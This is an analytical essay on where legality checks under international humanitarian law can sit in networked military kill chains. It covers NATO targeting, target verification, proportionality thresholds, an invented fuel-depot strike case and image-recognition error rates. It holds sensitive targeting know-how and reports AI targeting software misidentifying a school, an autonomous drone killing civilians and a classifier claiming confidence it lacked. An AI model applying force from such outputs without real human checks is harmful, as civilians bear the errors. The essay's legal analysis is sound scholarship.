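# Where to Place Legality Checks in a Distributed Military Kill Chain

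## Kill chains, kill webs and the law that applies before an attack

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, strikes it and assesses the result. A single fighter aircraft can complete the sequence with its own radar, pilot and missiles. Armed forces increasingly spread the steps across many sensors, databases, software tools, headquarters and weapons that share information over a network. International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. The main treaty text on those precautions, which dates from 1977, does not specify where in a network anyone should take them.

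### The steps of a strike

The Mitchell Institute's *Critical Attributes that Create a Kill Chain Advantage* (2023), a chart from an American air-power think tank, gives the usual six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Suppose a ground radar picks up a vehicle (find). A drone flies over to establish what the vehicle is and exactly where it is (fix), and somebody keeps it in view as it moves (track). A headquarters decides whether to strike, picks a weapon and obtains approval (target). A gun crew or an aircraft then attacks the vehicle (engage), and somebody assesses the damage and decides whether to strike again (assess). Most of the formal legal judgment happens in the target step, but it relies on facts from the first three steps, often gathered by people in another unit.

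How thoroughly a force works through the steps depends mostly on time. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners already know about, and it can take days or weeks. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the international lawyer Sari (2026), describes the NATO version. The commander issues guidance, and analysts locate and describe possible targets. Those that meet the standard go on a Candidate Target List. Staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. In target validation, a headquarters then decides whether each candidate is a lawful military objective and whether striking it would comply with the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when it may use force. Validation sorts the candidates into a Joint Target List, a Restricted Target List and a No-Strike List. Planners rank the targets they may attack, weigh the expected harm to civilians,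 and send the approved targets to the units that will strike them. Just before the strike, the crew must still obtain positive identification, which means confirming that what is in front of them is the target headquarters validated.

NATO doctrine uses "nominate" for the late step of putting a validated target forward for a strike. In wider use, target nomination means proposing a person or object for attack at any stage. The wider sense fits better now that software proposes some targets.

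Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for that process: a known launcher that has only just been located, a target that planners had identified but not selected, or something unexpected. Staff apply the same criteria more quickly and less formally, often within minutes and inside a single cell of an operations centre. According to US joint doctrine from 2018, which Sari cites, staff may not examine these targets in the same detail before the strike. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), a policy paper written for the debate on autonomous weapons, draws the same contrast and compares targeting to an iceberg, because the important decisions are made out of sight, well before a weapon becomes visible.

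The deliberate process carries its own risk, because its target lists go out of date. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, they reportedly carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, attributes that scale to decades of accumulated data. One US strike in that war hit a school, and *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) relays the allegation that the strike relied on out-of-date data. Reportedly, an algorithm identified the target and the people overseeing it missed the error. If that account is right, more time before the strike would not have helped unless someone had used it to recheck the target.

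### From chain to web

In a fixed chain, engineers connect a particular sensor to a particular headquarters and a particular weapon. A kill web lets commanders assemble a chain from whatever is available. If 20 sensors, 5 headquarters and 30 weapons can all exchange data, commanders can form 3,000 different chains. This appeals to militaries because destroying one part leaves many other routes open, and the enemy cannot easily predict which one an attack will take. It also creates a legal difficulty, because nobody can review 3,000 combinations in advance as if each were a separate weapon, and some will exist for only a few minutes.

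The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, developed one of the best-known forms of the idea, called mosaic warfare. In *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*, Magnuson (2018) reports the agency's explanation that existing weapons are like jigsaw pieces, each of which fits one place in one picture, whereas a commander should be able to combine forces like tiles. Dan Patt, who helped coin the term, wanted to separate sensing, deciding and acting so that any sensor could connect to any decision-maker and then to any weapon. An air-power expert quoted by Breaking Defense (2019) described platforms "decomposed" into their smallest practical functions. The obstacle at the time was that interfaces did not carry the necessary information, so a robot that spotted a tank could not simply pass the coordinates to a launcher in the rear. Mosaic warfare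 was always a concept with research projects attached, so larger programmes with similar aims are the place to look for progress.

The biggest such effort is the Pentagon's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which aims to connect selected forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace so that commanders can share and analyse information in real time. It is a concept to which every service contributes, with no single system at its centre. The Pentagon announced a first "minimum viable capability" in early 2024 (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*). A year later, the US Congress's audit office reported that, six years into the effort, the services were working largely in isolation and without clear goals (GAO, 2025).

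Since then, Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, has become the leading product. It hosts targeting workflows and automates parts of them. More than 100,000 personnel were using it as of September (Harper, 2026), and it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026). The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes more than $1.5 billion to widen access to it, according to a DefenseScoop story reposted by PubKGroup. The Army is building its own network, Next Generation Command and Control, on Lattice, a platform from the defence company Anduril. In October it awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the network to more units, beginning with I Corps (DefenseScoop, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). Two months earlier, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) had called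 for better schedule and cost information before the Army expands the network.

The British government announced its newer version, the Digital Targeting Web, in May 2025 and promised more than £1 billion for it. POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, describes a set of interconnected systems that will link "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" (mostly weapons) across the armed forces. In one of its hypothetical cases, a ground radar detects a suspected tank, the network alerts a commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon within reach. The government committed to a minimum version in 2026 and a fuller web in 2027. In *Military Intelligence*, a written answer to parliament, Pollard (2025), a defence minister, said that there was no date for full implementation. By November 2026,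 RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* found strong foundations and real technical progress, with gaps still to fill. Its recommendations include publishing the common architecture and testing integration at realistic scale.

The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a guide for industry, asks for "lightweight central orchestration" and "domain-owned products". This means the army, navy and air force will each own their parts, with as little central coordination as possible. That may well be sensible engineering, but it leaves open who could see a whole strike at once. Allies add to the difficulty, since the Ministry of Defence's *Military Intelligence* (2026), another written answer, treats exchanging targeting information with NATO forces as a core design requirement.

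Some countries have moved faster. Ukraine's DELTA, which POST lists as a comparable system, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to the Ukrainian government. But RUSI concluded in an August 2026 study of European targeting that seamlessly connecting any sensor, decider and effector was more a guiding vision than an operational reality. So the designers of these networks are still settling what information, including legal information, can pass between components.

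### The law before an attack

Three principles govern the choice of targets. Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The principle of precautions requires the attacker to take the steps needed to apply the other two, such as finding out what the target is and looking for a less harmful way to strike it.

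Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains the fullest statement of these precautions, as CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, an online legal guide from a cyber defence centre in Estonia, notes. Under Article 57 an attacker must:

- take constant care, throughout military operations, to spare civilians and civilian objects;
- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that it has no special protection of the kind that hospitals have;
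- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
- refrain from any attack likely to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected;
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive;
- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit;
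- pick, among several targets that offer a similar military advantage, the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

Some of these duties have a logical order. Sari points out that the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so verification has to come first. An officer cannot weigh the advantage of destroying a building without knowing what it is.

How much checking the law demands depends largely on the word "feasible". Britain and many other states take it to mean what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, counting both humanitarian and military considerations. The standard therefore varies with the means available. A gun crew with a map and a radio can check very little, but a headquarters that can call up yesterday's imagery in ten seconds would struggle to argue that looking at it was impracticable. A well-connected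 network therefore probably raises the amount of checking required. Time pressure has the opposite effect, for example when a target will vanish in two minutes. It is unsettled how much weight a commander may give to speed when the network itself has created the expectation of speed.

As of June 2025, 175 states had joined the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed in 1977 but never ratified. It accepts much of the content as customary law, including a general duty to take feasible precautions, though not always in the Protocol's exact words. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty to verify targets customary too, and Sari follows that view. Custom mattered in the 2026 war because Article 57 did not bind any of the three main parties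 as a treaty. The United States and Iran had signed the Protocol without ratifying it, and Israel had never signed.

### What counts as a legality check

A legality check is a step, human or automated, that can stop, delay or limit a strike because the strike fails a legal condition. A step that finds a problem but cannot do any of these things is not a legality check. Suppose a proposed strike would land 40 metres from a hospital on the no-strike list, the register of protected places that forces must not attack. The planning software might refuse to send the strike onward until a named officer changes the plan or overrules the block, or it might hold the strike until someone has looked at fresh imagery. It might instead show a warning that the operator can click past, or only log the match.

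Only the block and the hold are checks in themselves, although any of these measures could be marketed as a safeguard. The warning protects people only if the person who sees it has the time, information and authority to act. The log entry cannot prevent this strike, though investigators may later depend on it. A measure is a flag rather than a pause if the strike goes ahead when nobody responds. Some checks limit a strike without halting it, for instance by allowing only a smaller warhead or only an attack at night when the building next door is empty.

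### Software that advises and weapons that select

AI has two legally different roles in these networks. An AI decision-support system informs or recommends targeting decisions but applies no force itself. Project Maven, the American programme behind Maven Smart System, used computer vision to label objects in drone video for human analysts. Israel's Habsora, also called the Gospel, reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data to suggest targets. According to Sari, at least one human decision always comes between such a system's output and the use of force.

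An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has shot at incoming missiles in this way since 1980. Its operators still decide what kind of target it may attack, and the weapon then finds individual targets of that kind. Cole and Wilkinson cite a case from July 2026, when a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths there from a weapon with no human involvement. The school strike in Iran, as reported, was an example of decision support, since software identified the target and people were supposed to check it.

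The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons affects where a legality check can go. A person using decision support can still intervene after the software proposes a specific target, whereas the last human decision with an autonomous weapon comes before the machine selects what it will hit. The ICRC suggests that the operator must finish verifying before launch. But Sari, who divides the duty to verify into four parts, argues that no one can fully discharge it at activation, because it continues until someone or something has identified the actual person or object. The two kinds of system are also harder to separate in practice. Sari accepts that automation can reduce the human's role to confirming what the software proposes, and a person who confirms every proposal makes no real decision.

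### One attack, many places

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through from an advocacy group that tracks civilian harm, shows a strike decision divided among several people and software systems. An analyst reads a machine translation of a text message in a dialect they do not speak. Software matches the phone to a man named Christo, and a scoring system rates him seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, enough to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score. Unit command receives a generated report and quickly signs off on sending a drone. The drone's software then labels the people at the site as men of military age. The story stacks up errors for effect, but its division of labour is plausible.

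The legal duties do not divide in the same way. Article 57 applies to the attack, and whoever judges its legality has to consider the target, the weapon, the expected harm and the latest facts together. In a kill web, the translation may be in one database and the no-strike list in another, while a planner chooses the warhead and a drone crew has the live picture. The duty to cancel arises when it "becomes apparent" that something is wrong, but the person who notices may have no way to stop the attack.

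## Breaking the legal judgment into questions each component can answer

No single component holds all the facts needed to judge whether a strike is lawful, so designers must first split that judgment into smaller questions and identify the facts each one needs.

### The four parts of verification

Sari finds at least four steps in verifying a target, which Article 57 describes as one task. The attacker first gathers information about the possible target and its surroundings, then assesses how reliable that information is. The third step, legal characterisation, is deciding whether the thing described is a military objective and whether some other rule still protects it. The last step, individuation, is confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed the earlier steps.

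Suppose a drone photographs a long vehicle under some trees. An analyst compares the picture with a radio intercept from the same wood and notes that the picture is six hours old. A headquarters concludes that the vehicle is a rocket launcher, and therefore a military objective. When an aircraft arrives that afternoon, its crew still has to establish that the vehicle under the trees is that launcher. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a condensed version of the working paper, points out that even if everyone agrees that rocket launchers are lawful targets, the object a sensor has just detected may be an ice-cream van.

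The treaty spells out only the legal characterisation, and Sari derives the other steps from its wording and history. Verifying something means testing it against evidence, so the attacker must have evidence. The treaty's rules on doubt make sense only if the attacker has judged how good that evidence is. The duty covers "the objectives to be attacked", meaning particular people and objects, not a class of them. Courts have reasoned similarly. When a UN war crimes tribunal tried the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

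Other divisions are possible. Australian doctrine separates locating and observing a target from assessing it, and the lawyer Ian Henderson describes two stages, gathering and assessment. The four-part version suits a network better because different units, often in different places, do the four jobs.

### Who does each part in NATO's targeting cycle

Information gathering starts before anyone has identified a target. Under NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, planners first set target selection standards, which state how accurate and timely a detection must be, including how far off the reported location may be. Target discovery then produces candidates, and target development builds an intelligence folder on each. National rules can add requirements. Sari reports that the Danish manual asks for several types of information, preferably independent of one another.

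Intelligence staff assess reliability in a step called quality control. Legal characterisation happens at validation, which operations staff lead. A board makes the decision with support from legal advisers. The commander later approves the prioritised target list, which is a second chance to catch a legal problem. Individuation happens just before the strike, through positive identification. In dynamic targeting, the fix step gathers information, the target step includes the legal decision, and continuous tracking means nobody has to identify the target again at the end.

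Sari concludes that no single stage performs the whole duty. Validation looks most like "the legal check", but putting every check there would leave the duty incomplete. The staff who validate a target judge a description in a folder, and days or weeks may pass before anyone attacks the object it describes. The duty is complete only after positive identification confirms that the object is the one described in the folder.

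Positive identification cannot replace the earlier steps. According to NATO, it has two components, function and location. A crew that matches only the coordinates and the outline of a roof has confirmed the building's location but learned nothing new about its function. Sari also cites military targeting scholar Merel Ekelhof's warning that a single intelligence source can sometimes satisfy the formal procedure without showing that the object is a lawful target.

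When the work is divided, the legal duty still extends beyond headquarters. The UK manual applies it to anyone with any discretion over how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. Some of the work can also move to a machine. Sari gives the examples of the Harpy and the SPICE-250, two Israeli weapons that can individuate targets after launch.

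### The questions that verification leaves out

An attack on a fully verified target can still be unlawful, because the other duties in Article 57 still apply, including those on choosing weapons and calling off attacks. Sari argues that nobody can finish judging proportionality or the choice of weapon until a person or system has picked the specific target, because the harm depends on the target's location and surroundings. An estimate for "enemy radars" as a class cannot settle whether attacking a particular radar next to a block of flats would be proportionate.

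Proportionality involves two different kinds of question: how many civilians the attack is likely to kill or injure, and whether that is too many for what the attack would achieve. Vestner (2024) points out in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation through the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that armed forces already use computers for the first. A standard method of estimating collateral damage uses test data, past observations and modelling to give commanders a figure for likely civilian casualties.

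The second question compares military advantage with civilian casualties, which have no common unit. Vestner quotes the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who likened the two to apples and oranges. Researchers have nevertheless built a model that assigns numerical weights to both, and Vestner expects more of this as AI spreads through targeting. The weights in such a model are still a value judgment, made by whoever chose them, perhaps years earlier and without any particular attack in mind.

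Governments disagree about whether a machine may make legal assessments. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes two camps. One treats the question as technical and would let a machine make a legal assessment if engineers can express it in terms the machine applies reliably in the circumstances. The other holds that distinction, proportionality and precautions require human value judgments however good the technology becomes. Both expect the user to foresee whether an attack could have unlawful effects, so in either case the designer has to get the factual estimate to the person or machine that does the weighing.

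The whole set of questions might look like this. The times are rough and would vary from place to place.

| Question | Facts it needs | How fast the answer goes stale | Fact or weighing of values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is there? | Images, radar tracks, intercepts and reports, each with a time and place | Minutes for a vehicle, months or years for a building | Fact |
| How reliable is that information? | Age and origin of each report, independent confirmation, signs of deception | As soon as a conflicting report arrives | Mostly fact, plus a judgment about how much doubt is tolerable |
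| Is it a military objective with no special protection? | What the object is, who uses it and why, what destroying it would achieve, the no-strike list | Slowly for a tank, within hours for a house that troops are using | Fact and legal judgment |
| Is this the same object? | A live view or unbroken track, location, distinguishing features | Seconds after a crew loses sight of a moving target | Fact |
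| Would another weapon, time or target endanger fewer civilians? | Available weapons and their effects, civilian movements, other targets of similar value | Whenever civilians move or another weapon becomes free | Estimates, plus a judgment about what is feasible |
| Can the attacker warn civilians? | Ways of reaching them, time to leave, the cost of losing surprise | Hours, or less if the plan changes | Mostly a judgment about circumstances |
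| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Who will be nearby at the moment of impact, the weapon's effects, the expected military advantage | Minutes to hours | Weighing, based on a factual estimate |
| Should the attack stop? | Updates to the answers above, and a way to reach the weapon | Continuously, until nobody can call the weapon back | Fact, then weighing if the expected harm has changed |

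The line between fact and weighing is less clean than the last column suggests. Even the seemingly technical task of matching an image to a stored profile depends on someone's decisions about which features count as military and how close a match is close enough. The ICRC would let machines do technical tasks and reserve the legal determination for people, but Sari similarly objects that it is far from clear how to separate the two.

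Whether an answer is still valid depends on the kind of target as well as on how much time has passed. A tank is a military objective because of what it is, but a school that soldiers use as a headquarters is one only because of that use. It stops being one when they leave, unless it still qualifies for another reason. The experts whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted thought technical indicators were more reliable for targets like military bases than for ones like the school.

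No rule fixes how far ahead of a strike someone may make the legal assessment. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the dominant view among states is that it must be made closer to the strike when the surroundings are more changeable and civilians are more likely to be present. After an interruption, a new attack presumably needs a new assessment, but resuming the suspended one may not, and in practice it can be hard to tell which is happening.

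### How sure is sure enough?

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not require them to be right. States negotiating the Protocol chose this standard over wording under which attackers "shall ensure" that they had correctly identified a target, which they thought was unrealistic. What is feasible depends partly on the danger to troops who would have to go and look, and on how many other operations need the same reconnaissance drone.

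National manuals differ on how much certainty that effort has to produce. According to Sari:

- The United Kingdom gives a person or object the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial.
- Norway permits an attack only if it is more likely than not that the target is lawful.
- France and Spain require reasonable certainty.
- The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief and rules out attacks based on mere speculation. The fact that someone is a man of military age is not enough by itself.

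The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol is stricter than any of these, since it calls on attackers to seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Many specialists reject that as unworkable in war. Sari thinks it is wrong to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required should depend on what the attack would gain and the harm a mistake would do. That seems sensible for a commander, but it is awkward for an engineer who has to set the threshold in a configuration file.

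Only the Norwegian standard converts directly into a number (above 50 per cent). Vestner expects that other states will have to choose numbers too because software will require them. He offers 80 per cent as an example and argues that no threshold could sensibly fall below 50.

If each component applies the threshold separately, a strike can pass every check and still fail the legal standard. Suppose a force uses the Norwegian standard, and a strike is lawful only if some trucks carry fuel and the yard they have entered still belongs to the army. The sensor team is 70 per cent sure about the trucks and the database team is 70 per cent sure about the yard, so both checks pass. If the two possible errors are independent, the chance that both statements are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, which is below the standard. The threshold has to apply to the combined question, so whoever applies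 it needs each team's probability, not just its pass.

A confidence score may also apply to the wrong question. An image classifier that gives 95 per cent for "fuel truck" has not estimated whether the truck is military. And in an alliance, one unit may send "verified" to mean "more likely than not" while the unit that receives it takes it to mean "reasonably certain".

### Facts that a group holds only jointly

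Even perfect certainty in every component would not be enough, for a reason that computer scientists worked out for computer networks. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines several ways in which a group can know something. The weakest is distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact.

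Suppose one person knows that today is Tuesday, and another knows that the museum closes on Tuesdays. Neither knows that the museum is closed today, but together they have distributed knowledge of it. In Halpern and Moses's notation, if one member of a group knows ψ and another knows that ψ implies φ, the group has distributed knowledge of φ even if no member knows φ.

A group can also know a fact in stronger ways than distributed knowledge. If everyone in the group knows the fact, then someone knows it, and if someone knows it, the group has distributed knowledge of it. Neither implication holds in reverse in a network whose members have separate memories. Halpern and Moses call the move from distributed knowledge to one of the stronger states fact discovery. Their example is deadlock, in which several computers each wait for another to finish and none can proceed. The evidence is spread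 across the machines, so a detection program has to bring it together before any one of them can identify the deadlock.

A legality check needs S (someone knows), and that someone must be able to stop the strike. It does not need E (everyone knows), so designers don't have to tell every component everything, which would be slow and would spread secrets widely. In theory, one shared memory would also solve the problem. Halpern and Moses show that the different levels of knowledge become equivalent if the members' knowledge depends entirely on a memory they all share. Military networks are far from this, because units keep separate databases, radio links fail, and a person with access to a file may never open it. The definitions are also idealized in that they count only true statements as knowledge, while target databases contain mistakes.

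### A fuel depot at 09:20

The following case is invented, and every component in it works correctly.

On Monday evening, a civilian affairs cell agrees an evacuation route with officials from a nearby town. From 09:00 on Tuesday, families will walk along a road that passes a walled yard. The cell checks the route for mines and known fighting and finds neither. It has no access to strike plans, for reasons of secrecy.

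At 03:30 on Tuesday, a drone's camera shows six fuel trucks entering the yard. The images are sharp, and the operators interpret them correctly. The target database correctly lists the yard as a military fuel depot, and the yard is not on the no-strike list. At 04:00, planners estimate close to zero civilian deaths, using the current picture of the road, which is empty. A legal adviser agrees that the depot is a military objective, and the commander approves the strike. The first available weapon will arrive at 09:20. When it does, it compares the yard with a stored image, finds a match and attacks.

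The expected number of deaths is roughly the number of people within reach of the explosion and fire multiplied by each person's chance of dying, assumed here to be one in four.

- At 04:00 the road is empty: 0 × 0.25 = 0 deaths.
- At 09:20 about 120 people are within reach: 120 × 0.25 = 30 deaths.

The example assumes that losing the fuel would delay one enemy unit by a day, and that 30 civilian deaths would be excessive for that gain. The second point has to be an assumption because the law sets no numerical limit, and a commander who expected a much larger advantage might judge differently. On these assumptions, the strike would have been proportionate at 04:00 but is disproportionate at 09:20.

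Every local check passed. The trucks carried fuel, the yard was a depot, the no-strike list was clear, the estimate was accurate for the hour it described, the evacuation route was free of mines, and the weapon hit the right yard. Verification correctly found that the depot was still a military objective when the weapon arrived, so a better camera or a more accurate image matcher would have made no difference.

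The civilian affairs cell knew that a crowd would be on the road from 09:00, and the planners knew when the weapon would arrive and how far its effects would reach. From 04:00, therefore, the force had distributed knowledge that the strike would kill about 30 civilians, but for more than five hours nobody in the force knew this. A recheck at 09:00 would not have helped if it covered only whether the target was a depot.

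One message could have changed the outcome, but its effect would have depended on who received it. If the planners had learned of the route, they could have waited until the road cleared, looked for a smaller weapon or cancelled. If the civilian affairs cell had learned of the strike, it could have tried to move the route, but it could not have stopped the weapon, and more people would have known about a secret attack. Someone watching live video at 09:15 might also have seen the crowd, but that would have helped only if they could still call the weapon off.

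It is harder to determine whether any individual broke the law, because the proportionality rule concerns the harm that an attacker may expect. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders necessarily base their decisions on the information from all sources that is reasonably available to them at the time. A planner with no means of finding the evacuation plan might meet that standard, but one who could have found it with a single search of the same network would have a much weaker case.

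Some states want a single commander to be responsible for such decisions, while others accept that many people along the chain may share responsibility. Defenders of the shared model have argued, to Boulanin and colleagues or elsewhere, that it works as long as the chain of command is clear about how individual decisions interact. In the depot case, nobody had decided how an evacuation plan should affect a strike beside the same road.

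## Checks at the sensor and the intelligence source

The depot strike began with sharp images of six fuel trucks. The crew or software closest to an observation is usually best placed to assess its quality, and much of the information needed to do so is lost once the observation becomes a dot on another unit's map. This is a reason to make some checks at the source. The source can also take the more drastic step of refusing to supply the data.

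### What the source can measure

The position error in an observation of a moving target grows as the observation ages. Suppose a radar locates a lorry to within 50 metres, and the lorry can travel at 60 kilometres an hour, or 1,000 metres a minute. After t minutes it could be anywhere within 50 + 1,000t metres of the reported spot, so after three minutes the circle has a radius of about 3 kilometres and may contain a village. Software at the sensor can calculate this radius and withdraw the report once it grows too large. For a building, such as the Iranian school, the source should report both when a satellite last photographed it and when somebody last established what it was used for.

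A source can also look for signs of protection or civilian life, such as a red cross on a roof, children in a yard or a queue at a well. Any of these is a good reason to hold a detection back, but their absence proves much less. A hospital with an unmarked roof is still protected, and a school yard is empty at weekends. This check should therefore be able to raise doubt about a target but never clear it.

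Deception is harder to measure, because a camera can produce a flawless picture of an inflatable rocket launcher. Sari cites an expert manual on air and missile warfare under which attackers should consider possible enemy disinformation when they judge whether their sources are current and reliable. Sari thinks this will be hard to do in software, because judging the credibility of intelligence usually takes qualitative assessment that is difficult to formalise.

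### Standards set before anyone sees a target

NATO's target selection standards settle part of this judgment in advance. According to NATO doctrine, they cover the location error, the minimum size of the target, whether it is static or moving, and the time of acquisition. A commander might require that reports of mobile launchers be accurate to 100 metres and no more than ten minutes old. A detection with an 80-metre error would meet that standard when it is four minutes old, but not when it is twenty-five minutes old. The US Army calls a detection that fails a "target indicator", which may justify another look but not an attack.

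Standards like these are easier to apply than case-by-case judgment because nobody has to argue with an impatient commander about whether a report is good enough, and software can apply them automatically. They are a check rather than a flag only if they stop a detection that fails them from reaching a weapon, instead of giving the next unit a low score it can ignore.

But NATO designed the standards to help forces detect and hit things, so a report locating an ambulance to within one metre would satisfy every criterion on the list. Sari similarly argues that the discovery stage supplies data for verification but does not establish that anything is a military objective. A force could add its own legal criteria, for example by rejecting any report that omits the time of the last check for civilians.

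A fixed standard also works less well in a kill web than in a fixed chain. An error of 100 metres may be fine for a drone that will search the area again before attacking, but it is far too large for an unguided shell fired near houses. If the sensor crew does not know which weapon will use the report, the report has to state its margin of error.

### How often recognition is right

The best-known accuracy figures for military image recognition are dated and a poor guide to what the software can do today. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its score fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times, an American military newspaper, repeated these figures in 2026.

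Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told the newspaper in 2026 that automatic targeting works well against forces in the open but catches "less than half" of targets overall, because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's experience, not a controlled test, but it fits the older pattern in which performance depends heavily on conditions. People and simpler sensors have the same problem. In the 1991 Gulf War, smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells interfered with coalition airstrikes (Markham and Schmitt, 2013, *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*). A sensor can often measure haze, viewing angle and the number of pixels on the object, so its software could give no identification when conditions fall outside those in which engineers tested it.

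A confidence score does not remove the need for these checks. A score of 90 per cent should mean that about 90 of every 100 detections with that score are correct. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system rated its confidence at 90 per cent but was right only about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions. A rule that accepted any detection scored above 80 per cent would have offered almost no protection against this system's errors. The general who described the failure attributed it to the Air Force's poor choice of training data.

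Even an honest accuracy figure can mislead, because it mixes missed targets with false alarms. Matviyuk's complaint concerns misses, which waste a drone. False alarms are what put civilians at risk, and their share depends on what else is in the area. Imagine 10 rocket launchers among 1,000 civilian lorries. The software recognises 90 per cent of the launchers and mistakes only 2 per cent of the lorries for launchers:

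- correct alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alerts: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20

The software has classified 989 of 1,010 vehicles correctly (98 per cent), yet more than two-thirds of its alerts are for civilian lorries. On a front line with no civilian traffic, the same software would produce hardly any such errors. Whoever sets a threshold at the sensor therefore needs the false-alarm rate and a rough idea of the local traffic, neither of which is included in an accuracy figure from a test range.

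### One picture, several uses

Better recognition would not settle the facts on which legality depends. Sari notes that image-matching weapons classify objects by learned features that serve as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so their reliability depends on how closely the two correspond.

The people running a sensor may also not know why someone wants their data. A coastguard could use a thermal image of twelve people in a small boat to direct a lifeboat, while a strike cell could use the same image to aim a weapon. How accurate the image must be depends on who is using it, since a 500-metre error would matter little to the lifeboat crew but would rule out most strikes. In a network that lets new users subscribe to a feed, the sensor crew may never learn that the strike cell exists.

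One remedy is to make the user declare a purpose before the source releases the data. NATO already has a similar arrangement in the other direction. For offensive cyber operations, member states may withhold many details of a target from NATO staff, but they must provide the minimum needed for a legal review. A supplier of imagery could reasonably ask the user for the minimum about how the imagery will be used. However, the user's purpose may change after the data are released.

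### A red cross that computers can read

People and cameras can see a red cross on a hospital roof, but it can't identify the hospital's computer servers to a cyber attacker. According to the ICRC's *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026), the ICRC aims to solve this with a digital emblem that carries the red cross, red crescent and red crystal into digital systems through standard protocols, so that attackers can recognise protected assets and spare them from cyber operations. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on digital emblems. Its charter, IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, also mentions the Blue Shield, which marks cultural property.

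The group plans to put the emblem in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names and addresses. Before interfering with a server, a military cyber unit would look up the server's entry, find the emblem and check that it was genuine. One IETF proposal specifies the emblem's format and the arrangements for trusting it, which matter because anyone can copy a picture of a red cross.

The work is at an early stage. The IETF group must produce a list of requirements, then an architecture, then a protocol, in that order. It had hoped to issue its last call for comments on the requirements in November 2025. Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues published a further draft, *Digital Emblems* (2026), in July 2026, and it remains a work in progress. The ICRC launched the second phase of its project in Geneva the same week, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem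 Project, Phase II* (2026). The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is due to publish a related technical report, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, in January 2028.

Even a finished digital emblem standard would do little for a kill chain that ends in a physical strike. The emblem would mark servers and other networked assets, and a drone camera above a hospital would not detect it. Someone could build a similar signal for physical sites, but until then attackers have to rely on no-strike lists and their own sensors. A missing digital emblem would not prove that a site lacks legal protection, any more than a roof without a painted emblem does. An attacker who ignored the law could also use the emblems to find hospitals.

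### Refusing to supply

All the checks described so far work only if someone further along the chain respects the result. A source can withhold its data without that cooperation, so withholding is the strongest check available at this point in the chain, provided the attacker cannot get the same information elsewhere.

For years Britain helped the United States find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. The intelligence typically went to a multinational task force in Florida, and the US Coast Guard then stopped the boats, arrested the crews and seized the drugs. In September 2025 the US military began destroying such boats with lethal strikes. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, CNN, 2025) reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected trafficking vessels more than a month before the report. Anonymous sources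 said that British officials thought the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. The strikes had killed 76 people by the time of the report. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report false, but Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* noted that the British prime minister's office did not deny it.

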